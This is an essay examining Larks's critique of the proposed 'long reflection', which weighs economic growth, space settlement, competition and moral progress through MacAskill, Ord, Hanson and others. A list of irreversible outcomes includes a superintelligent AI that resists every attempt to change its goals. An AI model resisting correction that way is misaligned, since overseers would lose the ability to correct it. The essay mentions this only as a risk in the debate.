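# "The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation": Larks's critique of a pause for moral reflection

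## What the long reflection is and what Larks objects to

Larks (2022) argues in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* that if humanity held back economic growth and competition to spend centuries thinking about ethics, people might well get worse at it. Larks holds that moral inquiry should go on alongside growth and the settlement of space rather than before them.

Larks criticizes the long reflection, a proposal that the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have put forward in interviews and books since 2018. Both helped found effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Both are also longtermists, meaning they give great weight to people who may live thousands or millions of years from now. They suggest that once humanity is safe from catastrophe, it should spend a very long time studying what is of value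 before it does anything irreversible. The usual example is settling other star systems. MichaelA (2020) gathered the early statements of the idea in *Quotes about the long reflection* and found surprisingly few, mainly two interviews with MacAskill and a paragraph in the research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute.

### Safety first, then thought

Ord made the idea part of a larger plan, which he described in *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, a 2019 talk that previewed his book *The Precipice* (2020). He starts from existential risk, the risk of an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. Besides extinction, the obvious case, he counts a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a totalitarian regime that perpetuates itself indefinitely. He puts the total risk over the coming century at roughly one in six, mostly from things people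 do or may soon do. From the fossil record, he estimates that all the natural risks together come to at most about one in 10,000 per century.

The plan has three stages. Humanity first reaches existential security, where existential risk is low and stays low, by defusing the particular threats and building norms and institutions that keep new ones down. The long reflection follows, and after it humanity fulfils its potential, whatever the reflection has shown that to be. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord compared the sequence to looking after a building, where you put out the fires, fit alarms and sprinklers, and only then decide what to do with the place. Ord allows that people can start reflecting now, but later generations can take up the question of the ideal future, whereas only people alive during the dangerous period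 can get humanity through it.

*Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger's notes on the subject, quotes Ord's account in *The Precipice* of what would count as finishing the long reflection. The ultimate aim is to settle which kind of future is best. If moral questions have true answers, people should look for them. If they don't, Ord would accept whatever view people would converge on under ideal reflection or, if convergence is impossible, the best available compromise between the remaining views. MacAskill once suggested a crude compromise of this kind, in which each of ten billion people gets a share of the universe (perhaps a thousand galaxies) and is free to trade. He wasn't satisfied with it because, if there is a correct moral view, many of the owners might miss it.

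In a passage that MichaelA quotes, Ord says people need only be confident enough about the broad shape of their aim before each step that might fix a large part of the future. He does not ask for complete agreement. He wants the reflection to draw on science, engineering, economics and political theory as well as philosophy, because people also have to find out which futures are feasible. He wants the conversation to reach a consensus that people in a thousand years would still accept, and he told Wiblin and colleagues that present political discourse falls far short of that standard.

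A reader of MichaelA's collection asked how anything short of a totalitarian world government could stop a single group from taking an irreversible step on its own. MichaelA replied that nobody has a detailed answer, but that a civilisation which had reached existential security would probably have solved much of the problem on the way there. That seems right, but it relies heavily on the first stage. The EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection* summarises an objection to that stage, which it traces to Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson: to bring existential risk down to almost nothing, humanity would have to make large and irreversible decisions about global governance, space and the enhancement of human minds, the same decisions that the reflection is supposed to inform. Larks does not address this problem and assumes that the second stage has begun.

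### The case for waiting

MacAskill's argument starts from the fact that even people who thought hard about morality have made serious moral mistakes. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he defended slavery because he thought some people could have good lives only if others were slaves. The podcast episode notes from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2018) add the example of Immanuel Kant, an early proponent of universal democracy who also held that women had no place in civil society and that races differed in moral worth. If care and intelligence did not protect these two from such mistakes, they probably don't protect anyone now. So the present generation is very likely making grave mistakes too, and cannot tell which of its convictions are wrong.

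MacAskill concludes from this that people should invest in moral information, meaning research that might reveal the mistakes, and preserve their options so that they can act on what they learn. Countries that had slavery were able to abolish it, but the worry is about errors that cannot be corrected.

Lock-in is the fixing of values or institutions so firmly that later generations cannot change them. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill gives most attention to lock-in through artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Software does not age, and engineers can copy it exactly, so a regime that built such systems to serve its goals might keep those goals in force for as long as civilisation lasted. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts this inference because firms, cities and nations can also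 outlive any person, yet their values change all the time. MacAskill still holds the general worry. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, a later essay for the research group Forethought, he estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. This means that roughly a third of the present uncertainty about how well the future will go will have been resolved. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than extinction or a takeover by AI.

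Delay has a downside, because the universe is expanding and every year some galaxies pass permanently out of reach. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the annual loss at about one part in five billion. At that rate, waiting 10,000 years would forfeit two millionths of what humanity could have reached, and waiting a million years would forfeit 0.02 per cent. The delay looks well worth it if there is even a modest chance that reflection would prevent a serious error about what humanity should aim for.

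A long reflection looks good only for a civilisation that is already safe, though. If existential risk is one in six per century, the chance of surviving 100 centuries is about one in 80 million. At Ord's ceiling for natural risk, it is about 99 per cent. The argument therefore depends on the order of the stages, and a long reflection that started too early would be a disaster by its own standards.

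The argument also assumes that longer thought produces better views on the whole. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked MacAskill whether moral progress so far might have been a lucky random walk, in which case another thousand years of it might carry people back towards the average. MacAskill answered that moral progress is not in general a random walk, because many forces act on what people believe, and the question of what is right is one of them. Larks starts from a similar premise, but worries that the conditions of a long reflection might weaken the healthy forces and leave the others intact.

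### How long is long

Suggested lengths for the long reflection vary widely. In a January 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, MacAskill imagined perhaps ten billion people debating and working on the question of value for 10,000 years. He assumed they would have far more technology, intelligence and empirical knowledge than we have today. Since humanity or its successors may last for billions of years, he thought 10,000 years was trivial, and compared it to a person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. In the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, from September of that year, the figure was perhaps a million years.

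Ord suggests a shorter period in *The Precipice*, where he guesses that it would be worth spending centuries or more on reflection before any major irreversible change, and longer still before a project such as settling other galaxies. In his own book, MacAskill writes of "many centuries". He hedges his numbers with "maybe" and "perhaps", and all these figures serve mainly to show how little would be lost on a cosmic scale through even an enormous delay, not to forecast its length. MichaelA suspected that the long reflection would actually take less than 10,000 years.

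Will Aldred, in his *Long Reflection Reading List* (2024), reports more recent private discussions in which people took seriously a reflection of only weeks, with large numbers of very fast AI systems doing most of the thinking. Human culture would have little time to decay in a few weeks, so Larks's critique applies mainly to the older and longer versions.

### The pages that Larks quotes

Larks takes every quotation about the proposal from pages 98 to 102 of *What We Owe the Future*, except for one passage from the 80,000 Hours interview. The post does not mention Ord, so the dispute is with MacAskill's version of the proposal, mostly as presented in those few pages.

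In those pages MacAskill presents the long reflection as an ideal: a stable world, safe from calamity, in which people can debate what a flourishing society would be. He is less interested in where the process ends than in what it implies for institutions. He thinks people should keep their options open, which gives them a reason to resist even small lock-ins and to favour political experiments. He also thinks the world should have more cultural and intellectual diversity. According to *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a friendly review in the libertarian magazine Reason, he likens this to John Stuart Mill's case for liberty. He also endorses charter cities, new cities with their own laws, as places to try things out. He wants free speech, because better ideas need a way to spread, and he wants societies to discourage lying and brainwashing, above all by people in power. Fairly free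 migration would give some evidence about which societies are better to live in.

MacAskill would also limit competition between societies, perhaps including how populous any one country may become. He argues that if cultural evolution were left entirely alone, it would decide how the future goes, and would favor ideologies that are good at building military power and suppressing rivals. Here he and Larks come closest to disagreeing directly, since Larks fears what happens to ideas when that kind of pressure disappears. MacAskill admits that his position is paradoxical, because it requires locking in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He still wants as little lock-in as possible. In a passage that Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) reproduces, he says that if lock-in has to happen, it would be better to lock in open-minded and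 exploratory values, but that removing the risk altogether would be better still.

Hanson independently copied out many of the same sentences, and checking against his text shows that Larks's quotations are largely accurate. Small differences, such as "most flourishing society" where Overcoming Bias has "more flourishing", don't affect the meaning, but two cuts matter a little. Larks quotes MacAskill as saying that it would be worth spending many centuries "before spreading across the stars". In Hanson's fuller text, the centuries come before "irreversible actions", with locking in values and spreading across the stars as two examples. The shortened sentence makes space settlement look like the main issue. Larks also quotes MacAskill's remark that higher fertility or faster economic growth does not make a society morally superior, but leaves out the contrast that follows, that moral views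 improve chiefly through reason, reflection, empathy and persuasion based on them. With the contrast restored, the remark is about what counts as evidence of moral progress, not a claim that growth is bad.

### The post

Larks published the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, on 1 September 2022. Larks is a pseudonym, and the only personal details Larks gives in the post are having been a philosophy major and instinctively liking the idea of the long reflection. The economist Tyler Cowen had popularized the phrase "the Great Stagnation" with a 2011 book of that title, but Larks does not mention him.

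Larks calls the post a red-team exercise, meaning a deliberate search for ways a plan could fail. Here that covers plausible ways people might carry out the plan badly, against the wishes of those who proposed it. Larks concedes at the start that the critique may not apply at all to a charitable version of what MacAskill and others meant, or should have meant. The critique is of a reflection with fairly harsh anti-growth attitudes, which Larks considers a natural reading of the proposal and one that future generations might choose if nobody objected. Because Larks is asking how the plan could go wrong, pointing out that MacAskill never proposed this version is not a full reply. But Larks still has to show that this version is likely.

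After setting out the proposal, Larks argues that necessity, war and commerce have historically kept human thinking in touch with reality, and that a long reflection would remove much of this pressure. One objection is that competition teaches people about the physical world and not about morality. Larks replies mainly that practical work trains habits of careful thought that moral philosophy can use. Larks then contrasts universities with private firms in an argument about how ideas are selected, and claims that politics in a society without growth turns into a fight over shares, in which people use moral language as a weapon. Larks finds MacAskill's safeguards against deception too narrow to prevent any of this. Larks devotes a separate section to migration as the most promising substitute for the lost pressure, but judges it inadequate, partly because of MacAskill's own suggestion about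 population limits. In the conclusion, Larks grants that a large effort to find our moral mistakes makes sense, and objects only to stopping everything else for it.

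## Whether a long reflection would require stagnation

Larks's title ties the long reflection to stagnation, meaning a lasting halt or near halt in economic growth and technological progress. MacAskill and Ord might be asking humanity to give up growth, though Larks admits that the plan may not include a ban on it. They might be asking humanity only to put off settling space, which Larks supposes would "presumably" limit the resources available for growth in the end. Or the people who carried out the plan might turn against growth, whatever MacAskill and Ord wanted. Larks takes such harsh anti-growth attitudes as a natural reading. Most of the critique depends on this last step, but Larks gives it only one sentence.

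### What MacAskill and Ord wrote about growth

Neither MacAskill nor the Global Priorities Institute proposes stopping growth. MacAskill came closest in his 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, where he imagined tens of thousands of years in which people would "not really do anything" about moving to the stars or building civilisation in one particular way. Although this sounds static, he imagined the same people having far greater technological power than ours, and he wanted them to avoid committing to one plan. When he spoke to the Future of Life Institute later that year, he supposed that they would have dealt with poverty on the way, and he talked about AI systems running the economy. In the paragraph MichaelA quotes, the Global Priorities Institute gives spreading to the stars as its example of an irreversible decision and doesn't mention growth.

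*What We Owe the Future* also has a chapter on stagnation, a prospect that terrifies MacAskill, according to The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*. A hostile review, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), identifies the two trends behind his argument, which are that innovation keeps getting harder and that people have fewer children as their countries get richer. As a result, each advance needs more researchers while the supply of researchers levels off. AI systems that could do research might get around both problems. MacAskill fears that a civilisation that stalled too early would be able to destroy itself but not protect itself for a very long time.

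This chapter is weaker evidence against Larks than it looks. The danger it describes applies to a world that is still at risk, and the long reflection starts only when the risk has gone. MacAskill could, without contradicting himself, want growth now and not mind much if it slowed later.

Muehlhauser's *Investigating the Long Reflection* (2023), an essay that Aldred includes in his *Long Reflection Reading List*, bears more directly on the question. Muehlhauser's three goals for the period are to find out what is of value, negotiate a framework for settling space, and learn as much basic science as those two tasks require, which he thinks may be nearly all of it. A society pursuing these goals would still make a great deal of scientific progress, though it might not build everything it learned how to build. Yet when Larks pointed out the critique in a comment on the essay, Muehlhauser replied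 that he very much shared the worry, so he evidently did not think that including science in the plan had removed the danger.

### When a ban on settlement would start to bind

Larks is right that a civilisation confined to one solar system would run into limits, but rough arithmetic suggests they are a long way off. The Sun gives out about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity now uses. If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, it would take about 1,500 years to reach the Sun's entire output. A reflection of a few centuries would end well before then, but growth would stall during one of 10,000 years unless people found ways to keep getting richer without using more energy.

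But lifting the ban wouldn't sustain growth for 10,000 years either. An economy that grew by 2 per cent a year for that long would end up about 10^86 times its present size, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Settlers can't travel faster than light, so their territory can grow at most with the cube of the time elapsed, which eventually falls far behind any steady percentage rate. Growth at familiar rates therefore has to stop within a few thousand years whether or not anyone leaves the solar system, and it seems unfair to blame the long reflection for that.

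### Why people might turn against growth anyway

There is a better case for Larks's assumption than the one Larks makes. In *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers two rivals who want to stop competing until they have worked out what they value. They would have to stop fighting and also halt any economic development that could later give one of them an advantage. MacAskill wants to prevent any culture from growing strong enough to conquer the others "through economic or military domination". Officials with that job would have to monitor which cultures were growing fastest, and might well find it easier to slow the leader down than to speed up all the others.

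A ban on space settlement would also encourage stagnation. The richer and more capable a society becomes, the more groups in it could launch a spacecraft without permission. Whoever enforced the ban would therefore have a reason to dislike industrial growth, even if the founders of the long reflection had welcomed it.

People may also get used to stagnation. In an EA Forum discussion of Robin Hanson's criticism of the long reflection, one commenter pointed out that humans had lived through tens or hundreds of thousands of years with little technological change, and that many political movements today aim to slow change. Another doubted that people would pay for research on Alzheimer's disease and then accept, for thousands of years, a ban on any treatment that extended life beyond 120. Both observations seem right to me, but they apply to different technologies.

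### Hanson on world government

Hanson (2021), in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, also argues that a long reflection would require a static society, but for a different reason. Many people make similar small, everyday decisions at about the same time, and within a few decades these add up to changes so broad and deep that they would be enormously difficult to undo. (The spread of the car is a fair example, though not his.) Preventing irreversible change for centuries would therefore require preventing these changes too. Hanson thinks that would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and would amount to world government.

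Larks argues that people living under such a government would grow used to a static world of debate about values, and that many would come to think it the proper way to live. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every attempt, and it might go on forever.

Ord saw part of this danger. In passages from *The Precipice* that Hanson quotes in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, Ord warns that a single world state could bring global totalitarianism or lock in bad values, and says he would prefer the bare minimum of binding international constraints. The disagreement is about whether that minimum would be enough.

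One reader on the EA Forum thought a long reflection could allow a great many changes that are very hard to reverse, as long as it firmly ruled out those that are irreversible even in principle. Hanson answered that reversibility depends on the resources and coordination required. If people were willing to use enough resources, he wrote, it isn't clear that any choice except total extinction would be irreversible.

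That answer seems too strong, because some things are beyond recall at any price. Muehlhauser lists several:

- spacecraft that have travelled out of reach
- messages sent to extraterrestrials
- a superintelligent AI that resists every attempt to change its goals
- more speculatively, alterations to human consciousness that nobody who had undergone them could leave behind

A government could watch for these few things without policing everyday life. But Ord's own examples of steps to delay also include genetic improvements to human biology and the freedom to adopt new biological forms, which could spread one family at a time, in the gradual way Hanson describes. Forbidding such changes would take enforcement that starts to look like Hanson's world government, while allowing them might let people's values drift a long way during the reflection. Neither Ord nor MacAskill has said exactly which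 changes should be forbidden.

Muehlhauser proposes a partial remedy for Hanson's fear that the regime would never end. People could agree at the outset to continue only as long as evidence and argument were still changing their minds. They could also decide then how to divide resources or hold a vote if they never agreed. This would stop a small group from prolonging the reflection by withholding its consent, but a majority that had come to love the static world could still rewrite the agreement.

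Hanson worries about the power needed to stop a society from changing, while Larks worries about how well people would think in such a society. Larks would therefore object even if everyone on Earth had freely agreed to stop growing. Banning only a short list of technologies would largely satisfy Hanson, but it would satisfy Larks only if growth and rivalry continued under the ban.

### Expanding while reflecting

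Larks proposes instead that the reflection happen alongside "economic advance and intergalactic colonisation". MacAskill could accept the economic advance, so the disagreement is about settlement, which may be impossible to undo because of the distances.

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates how far anything leaving Earth can travel. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so even light that sets out today can reach only those galaxies now within 16.5 billion light years. A ship that goes more than half that distance can never return or send a signal home. Even much nearer settlements would be practically impossible to control from Earth. The Virgo galaxy cluster is 50 million light years away, so a message telling settlers there that their founders had made a terrible moral mistake would take at least 50 million years to arrive.

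Self-replicating probes make the problem worse, because one small craft could use the material of a star system to build copies of itself, which would go on to other systems and do the same. Muehlhauser points out that if the first arrivals devoted a system to defence, later arrivals might never dislodge them, and that a war between such probes could turn a significant part of the universe into weapons.

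An EA Forum contributor suggested that settlers could reflect during the journey, which would take thousands or millions of years. If they concluded that settlement was wrong, they could turn back or destroy themselves. This relies on every crew reaching that conclusion and acting on it, and the crews most certain of their values would be the least likely to turn around.

Intergalactic settlement would also provide little of the practical pressure that Larks wants. The nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is about 2.5 million light years away, so no ship could cover even 1 per cent of the distance in 10,000 years. The people reflecting at home would have the challenge of building the ships, but they could not trade with other galaxies or learn how societies there were doing. Settlements around nearby stars could send back news within decades, so a more modest version of Larks's plan is more attractive.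 Aldred also finds it plausible that humanity should start expanding before the reflection is over. He cites the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, who thinks reflection may continue into the deep future as new and perhaps local questions come up.

### What waiting would cost

The case for going early would be stronger if delay lost more of the future's value. Christiano roughly estimates that each year of delay loses a billionth of that value, so 10,000 years would lose one part in 100,000.

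*The Edges of Our Universe* gives the reachable region a radius of about 16.5 billion light years, shrinking by about one light year per year. Volume varies with the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is about three divided by 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. This is close to the one part in five billion that Ord gives in *The Precipice*. About three galaxies out of some 20 billion are lost each year, so a 10,000-year delay would lose about 30,000, and losing 1 per cent of the total would take some 55 million years. Christiano's estimate is about five times higher, but the loss is tiny on either figure.

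These calculations assume that everyone waits. If one group waits while another launches, the group that waits could lose far more than a few galaxies. A reader raised this problem with Christiano, saying that competition would normally lead groups to settle space as fast as possible. Christiano replied that he expected strong global coordination before anyone settled space. Muehlhauser adds that on some views of what matters, delay would lose a great deal of value, so some groups would have a motive to stop waiting.

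Even if delay would lose little of the future's value, that would not answer Larks's objection. Christiano estimates that 10,000 years of reflection is worthwhile if it improves the expected value of the future by more than one part in 100,000. But Larks fears that a stagnant reflection would leave people with worse moral views than they started with, in which case it would be a mistake even if the delay itself did no harm.

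### Viatopia, and Ord's reply to Wei Dai

MacAskill now prefers a broader idea, which he calls viatopia. In a January 2026 essay, he proposes that humanity aim for a halfway stage from which a society is likely to reach something close to the best possible future, even if nobody there yet knows what that future would look like. He describes the long reflection as one proposal for what viatopia might look like. His provisional list of what any such society would want includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, technological capability, the gains from trade, very low catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war.

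This is far from a harsh anti-growth programme, but it doesn't fully answer Larks's worry about what happens to people's thinking once growth stops. Abundance only describes how wealthy a society is, and a society could be extremely rich despite having stopped growing centuries ago.

Ord gave his own clarification in 2026, in an exchange with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about the difficulty of philosophy. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) argued that the term "long reflection" makes it sound as if humans merely need more time to think. Dai believes that humans are too flawed to build extremely powerful technologies safely, and that correcting these flaws will take a long process that may fail. Ord replied that he saw the two ideas as parts of the same thing.

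Dai then asked whether the reflection was supposed to come before or after superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in every field. In the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord answered that he had envisaged it coming before, and thought MacAskill had too. He wrote that humanity doesn't have to run the risk of building superintelligence, and that in an ideally managed world it would develop narrower and safer tools instead, like Wikipedia and theorem provers. He would like the reflection to last thousands of years, with millions as an upper bound before the losses became appreciable. He would not give it a formal structure, since philosophy has made progress for three thousand years without one.

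Ord also called it a "straw man" to suppose that the long reflection would ban all new technology until people had proved it safe or finished reflecting, and named Hanson as someone who argues against that version. He said that he and MacAskill would delay only radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligence or the spread of humanity through the galaxy, until they knew that the risk was low or unavoidable, or had found a safer version. This is a good answer to the claim that the proposal prohibits growth, but a weaker one to Hanson, who had argued that ordinary changes become irreversible in combination, whatever the proposers intended to restrict.

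Ord's memory of what MacAskill had in mind is also hard to reconcile with the 2018 interviews, in which MacAskill spoke of vast intelligence and of AI systems supplying moral arguments for humans to judge. Muehlhauser likewise thought that a civilisation safe enough to start reflecting would almost certainly already have transformative AI.

Growth during a long reflection depends a good deal on whether superintelligence comes first. If it does, the reflection begins with enormous productive power. If it comes afterwards, people would spend perhaps thousands of years without the technology most likely to keep growth going. By the reasoning in MacAskill's chapter, ideas would get harder to find and populations would level off or shrink, so growth could fade even if nobody banned it. Ord's narrower tools might make up for some of this, but he has not said whether he expects them to sustain growth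 for that long.

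## Whether moral thinking gets worse without growth and competition

Larks thinks a long reflection could damage moral thinking in two ways. Without competition, people could hold mistaken ideas and suffer little for it. Without growth, people could get richer only if others got poorer, and would use moral arguments to bring this about. The evidence for these two claims is quite different, partly because many societies have had fierce competition with hardly any growth.

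### How catchy ideas might win

Larks's historical claim is that the world has punished bad thinking. A tribe could adopt only so many self-destructive customs before it could no longer hunt. War selected against societies that turned inwards, and in peacetime firms that misunderstood their customers lost money. Competitive discipline is a convenient name for this pressure, under which people with badly mistaken beliefs lose influence to people with more accurate ones. The argument then goes as follows:

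1. War, commerce and scarcity reward people who understand the world and take influence away from people who don't.
2. A long reflection would weaken these rewards, since it would have little or no war, limits on population and no settlement of space.
3. People would still adopt some ideas for good reasons. But other ideas would go on spreading because they are fun to believe, make the believer look good, help believers demand resources together, or bring shame on anyone who disagrees.
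4. Without competitive discipline, these catchy ideas would gain ground on the well-reasoned ones.
5. Moral inquiry would therefore get worse.

Larks bases the third step on Richard Dawkins's theory of memes, which are ideas or practices that people copy from one another. A meme can spread widely without being true, which is hard to deny. The argument could fail at the fourth step, which Larks offers as a worry without trying to estimate how strong the various pressures are.

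Some made-up numbers, which are not Larks's, show why their strength matters. Imagine that an accurate idea and a catchy one start with equal followings. The catchy idea gains 2 per cent more followers each generation. The accurate one gains 3 per cent while competition rewards it, and only 0.5 per cent once competition has gone. With generations of 25 years, the accurate idea's share of all followers would be:

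| Growth of the accurate idea | After 300 years | After 2,500 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent a generation | 53% | 73% | 98% |
| 0.5 per cent a generation | 46% | 19% | 0.3% |

If people's deliberate efforts to select better ideas added 1.5 points to the lower rate, the two ideas would be level again, and 2.5 points would make up everything lost. A long reflection is supposed to strengthen these efforts, so Larks and MacAskill really disagree about how much those efforts can achieve. The loss also depends on how long the reflection lasts: it is modest over Ord's "centuries", but over MacAskill's 10,000 years a small disadvantage nearly eliminates the accurate idea.

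The calculation also assumes that competition used to favour accurate ideas. That is reasonable for ideas about engineering but much less clear for moral ideas.

### Whether competition ever rewarded moral truth

Larks anticipates the objection that competition teaches people facts, such as how to build ships and sell cloth, but that facts about how things are don't by themselves establish how they ought to be. Philosophers trace this gap between "is" and "ought" to David Hume. Larks also mentions the orthogonality thesis, a claim from AI theory that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If something similar is true of societies, people with very backward technology might still make great moral progress.

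The objection has a good deal of historical support. The rival states of early modern Europe got steadily better at navigation, finance and war, and Europeans and their colonists used these skills to carry off about 12.5 million Africans as slaves. Competing traders profited from understanding winds and sugar prices, but lost no business by being wrong about whether they could own people. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, while the trade was still profitable, after a long campaign of argument, testimony and religious appeal. This kind of case supports MacAskill's fear that unguided cultural evolution favours military power over goodness.

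The first of Larks's two answers is that, on some views of ethics, moral truths are closely connected to facts, so what people should think about autonomy or love depends partly on what happens when people are free to choose or to love. This shows that ethics needs facts, but not that those facts must come from war or commerce. A society can also learn by observation and experiment, as it would in Ord's version of the long reflection.

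Larks puts more weight on the other answer, that practical work trains habits such as following a chain of logic and staying open to new arguments, which people can then use in moral philosophy. The engineers don't have to do the philosophy themselves, as long as engineering gives logical thinking a high status and makes the necessary training easy to get. This is plausible, but good habits of reasoning have often coexisted with moral blindness. The engineers who built Germany's V-2 rocket solved extremely hard problems under the pressure of a world war, and they used concentration camp prisoners as forced labour. Larks could reply that a society without engineers would have done no better, and nobody has the evidence to settle that.

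Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, also doubts that people can do moral philosophy in a vacuum, but because he thinks it may have to take place within ordinary life. On this view, people learn what matters by raising children, falling ill, keeping promises and quarrelling with neighbours (the examples are not his), and a civilisation without such experiences would have nothing to reflect on, however well it reasoned. Stocker's doubt should be easier to answer than Larks's, since most descriptions of the long reflection seem to allow ten billion people to go on living ordinary lives for 10,000 years while some of them do philosophy. Larks would still worry that their societies would not suffer for believing nonsense.

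Stocker also questions whether there is a single best future to discover. If there isn't, it is harder to say what it would mean for moral inquiry to get worse. Larks briefly considers that moral progress may be impossible, and in that case would prefer to at least have physical progress, with competition and the need to survive keeping values from drifting arbitrarily. Larks adds "though perhaps not!", and the doubt is fair, because competition also changes values in directions nobody chooses.

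### Rival states and the Republic of Letters

The best historical case for Larks comes from Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, though Larks doesn't mention him. Mokyr asks why sustained technological progress began in Europe. His answer, as summarised in *An interview with Joel Mokyr, author of A Culture of Growth*, is that Europe had many states and churches that competed fiercely, while its scholars belonged to a single network of letters and publications, the Republic of Letters. China had comparable intellectual unity but much less rivalry between neighbouring states.

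Rivalry helped thinkers, according to Times Higher Education's review of Mokyr's *A Culture of Growth*. No ruler could suppress an idea everywhere, because its author could flee to another country. Courts also competed to host the most famous thinkers, so scholars had a reason to publish their discoveries instead of keeping them secret, and publication exposed those discoveries to criticism.

So competition can improve thinking about much more than weapons and trade, and the same network carried arguments for religious toleration and against judicial torture, which supports Larks's argument. But Mokyr's case also shows how much depended on the scholars' own rules. A VoxEU column on Europe's rise describes a Republic of Letters that set standards of conduct for its members, above all that any belief was open to challenge. In one of the column's examples, the schools of Europe condemned William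 Harvey's discovery that blood circulates, but leading physicians later confirmed it. Harvey's view prevailed because other physicians judged it to be right, and no army or firm had to lose out. A long reflection would rely on this kind of deliberate selection.

The Europe that Mokyr describes also had competition without much growth. Average incomes grew by only a small fraction of 1 per cent a year during most of the period, and he explains how a culture of inquiry led to growth, not the reverse. If the Enlightenment could begin in a nearly stagnant economy, stagnation alone need not ruin moral thought. Some of what Mokyr thinks mattered might survive in a peaceful world of many independent societies, but it would not survive under a world government that could silence a thinker everywhere.

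### Japan's closed period

Larks's historical example is Japan, whose rulers severely restricted foreign contact from the 1630s to the 1850s. Larks writes that, "to my knowledge", the country didn't use its isolation to produce any great advance. That is too harsh. The mathematician Seki Takakazu worked out a theory of determinants in 1683, about ten years before Leibniz described his own. Merchants at the Dojima rice exchange in Osaka traded what many historians regard as the first organised futures contracts, and the government licensed the market in 1730. In 1804 the surgeon Hanaoka Seishu removed a breast tumour from a patient under general anaesthesia, about forty years before Western surgeons began using ether.

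Even so, Japan fell far behind Europe in physics and industry, and in 1853 it had no ships that could match American steamships. Secrecy was part of the reason. Schools of mathematics guarded their methods, and Hanaoka made his pupils promise not to reveal his anaesthetic, so it did far less good than it could have. Mokyr argues that European scholars who competed for fame had a reason to publish.

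Japan is an imperfect test. It kept up some trade with the Dutch, Chinese and Koreans, and its merchants competed vigorously at home. For two centuries it lacked war and easy access to foreign ideas. A global long reflection would also remove war, but it would have no foreigners to shut out. Japan's rulers wanted to stay in power rather than find out what was right, so their record is weak evidence about a society that set out to examine its values.

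### Universities and firms

Larks's modern example is the spread of what Larks calls "woke" ideas, which Larks regards as mostly not aimed at truth. Larks thinks these ideas became much more entrenched in universities than in private business because a firm that hires for opinions instead of ability loses money, whereas academics depend on their colleagues' approval and face few consequences for bias in hiring or publishing.

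The difference Larks describes is probably real, at least in the United States, where many universities asked job applicants for statements about diversity and academics lean well to the left of the general public. Larks's explanation for it is less certain. Universities also attract different people, and their students are young, which could help explain the difference. Universities compete intensely for students, staff and grants, though a good reputation helps them more than being right does. Many large American companies adopted diversity programmes very quickly in 2020, then cut them back a few years later when lawsuits and political pressure made them risky. Universities cut theirs back too, under much the same pressure, so the companies' retreat doesn't show that profit was the cause.

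A fairer test would compare parts of the same university. If Larks is right, the ideas should have spread least in fields where mistakes show up quickly, such as engineering, and most in fields where they don't. Academics' party affiliations roughly follow this pattern, but people also choose their fields partly by temperament. The example also assumes that these ideas are mistaken, which is one of the things people would debate in a long reflection. A reader who thinks universities were quicker to notice real injustices will draw the opposite lesson.

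Commerce also pays people to spread catchy ideas. Newspapers, advertisers and social media companies earn money by holding attention, and a flattering falsehood often holds it better than a dull truth. A firm has to predict correctly what its customers will buy, but it can do that without knowing what is good for them.

### When nobody can get ahead

Larks's other mechanism depends on growth. In a growing economy, most people can improve their position over a lifetime without taking from others. Larks argues that without growth, society becomes essentially zero-sum, where one person's gain is another's loss. People then put their effort into political manoeuvring, and moral appeals become a way to claim resources. Someone who makes such an appeal has already decided that he and his allies deserve more.

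Larks overstates what a lack of growth means. In an economy of constant size, a baker and a carpenter still both gain when they trade, and everyone loses if people stop working. Larks writes of societies in which cooperation for mutual profit is impossible and reward doesn't depend on output, but that describes a badly run economy, not simply a static one. Improvement over time does become zero-sum, since the average person can't be better off than before. That may be enough for Larks's argument if people care most about getting ahead.

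In a talk on his book *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, the Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman (2005) argued that people judge their lives against how they lived ten or twenty years ago and how their parents lived. Societies tend to become more tolerant, fair and democratic when most people feel they are getting ahead, and these gains stop or reverse when most feel stuck. Friedman attributes the effect to growth, not the level of income. If he is right, the abundance MacAskill wants for viatopia would not keep a stagnant society open-minded.

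Friedman's main evidence is American history since the Civil War. In *Economic Growth and the Moral Society*, he connects hard times in the 1880s and 1890s with the rise of Jim Crow segregation laws and agitation against immigrants. He finds a similar pattern in the 1920s, when the Ku Klux Klan revived and Congress passed discriminatory immigration quotas. In *The Moral Case for Growth* (2005), he blames the stagnation of middle-class living standards from the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s for much of the intolerance of those years, and notes that it eased when incomes rose again. The American economy as a whole grew over those two decades, but most families benefited little. Growth alongside reflection, which is what Larks wants, might therefore do little good if only a few people gained from it.

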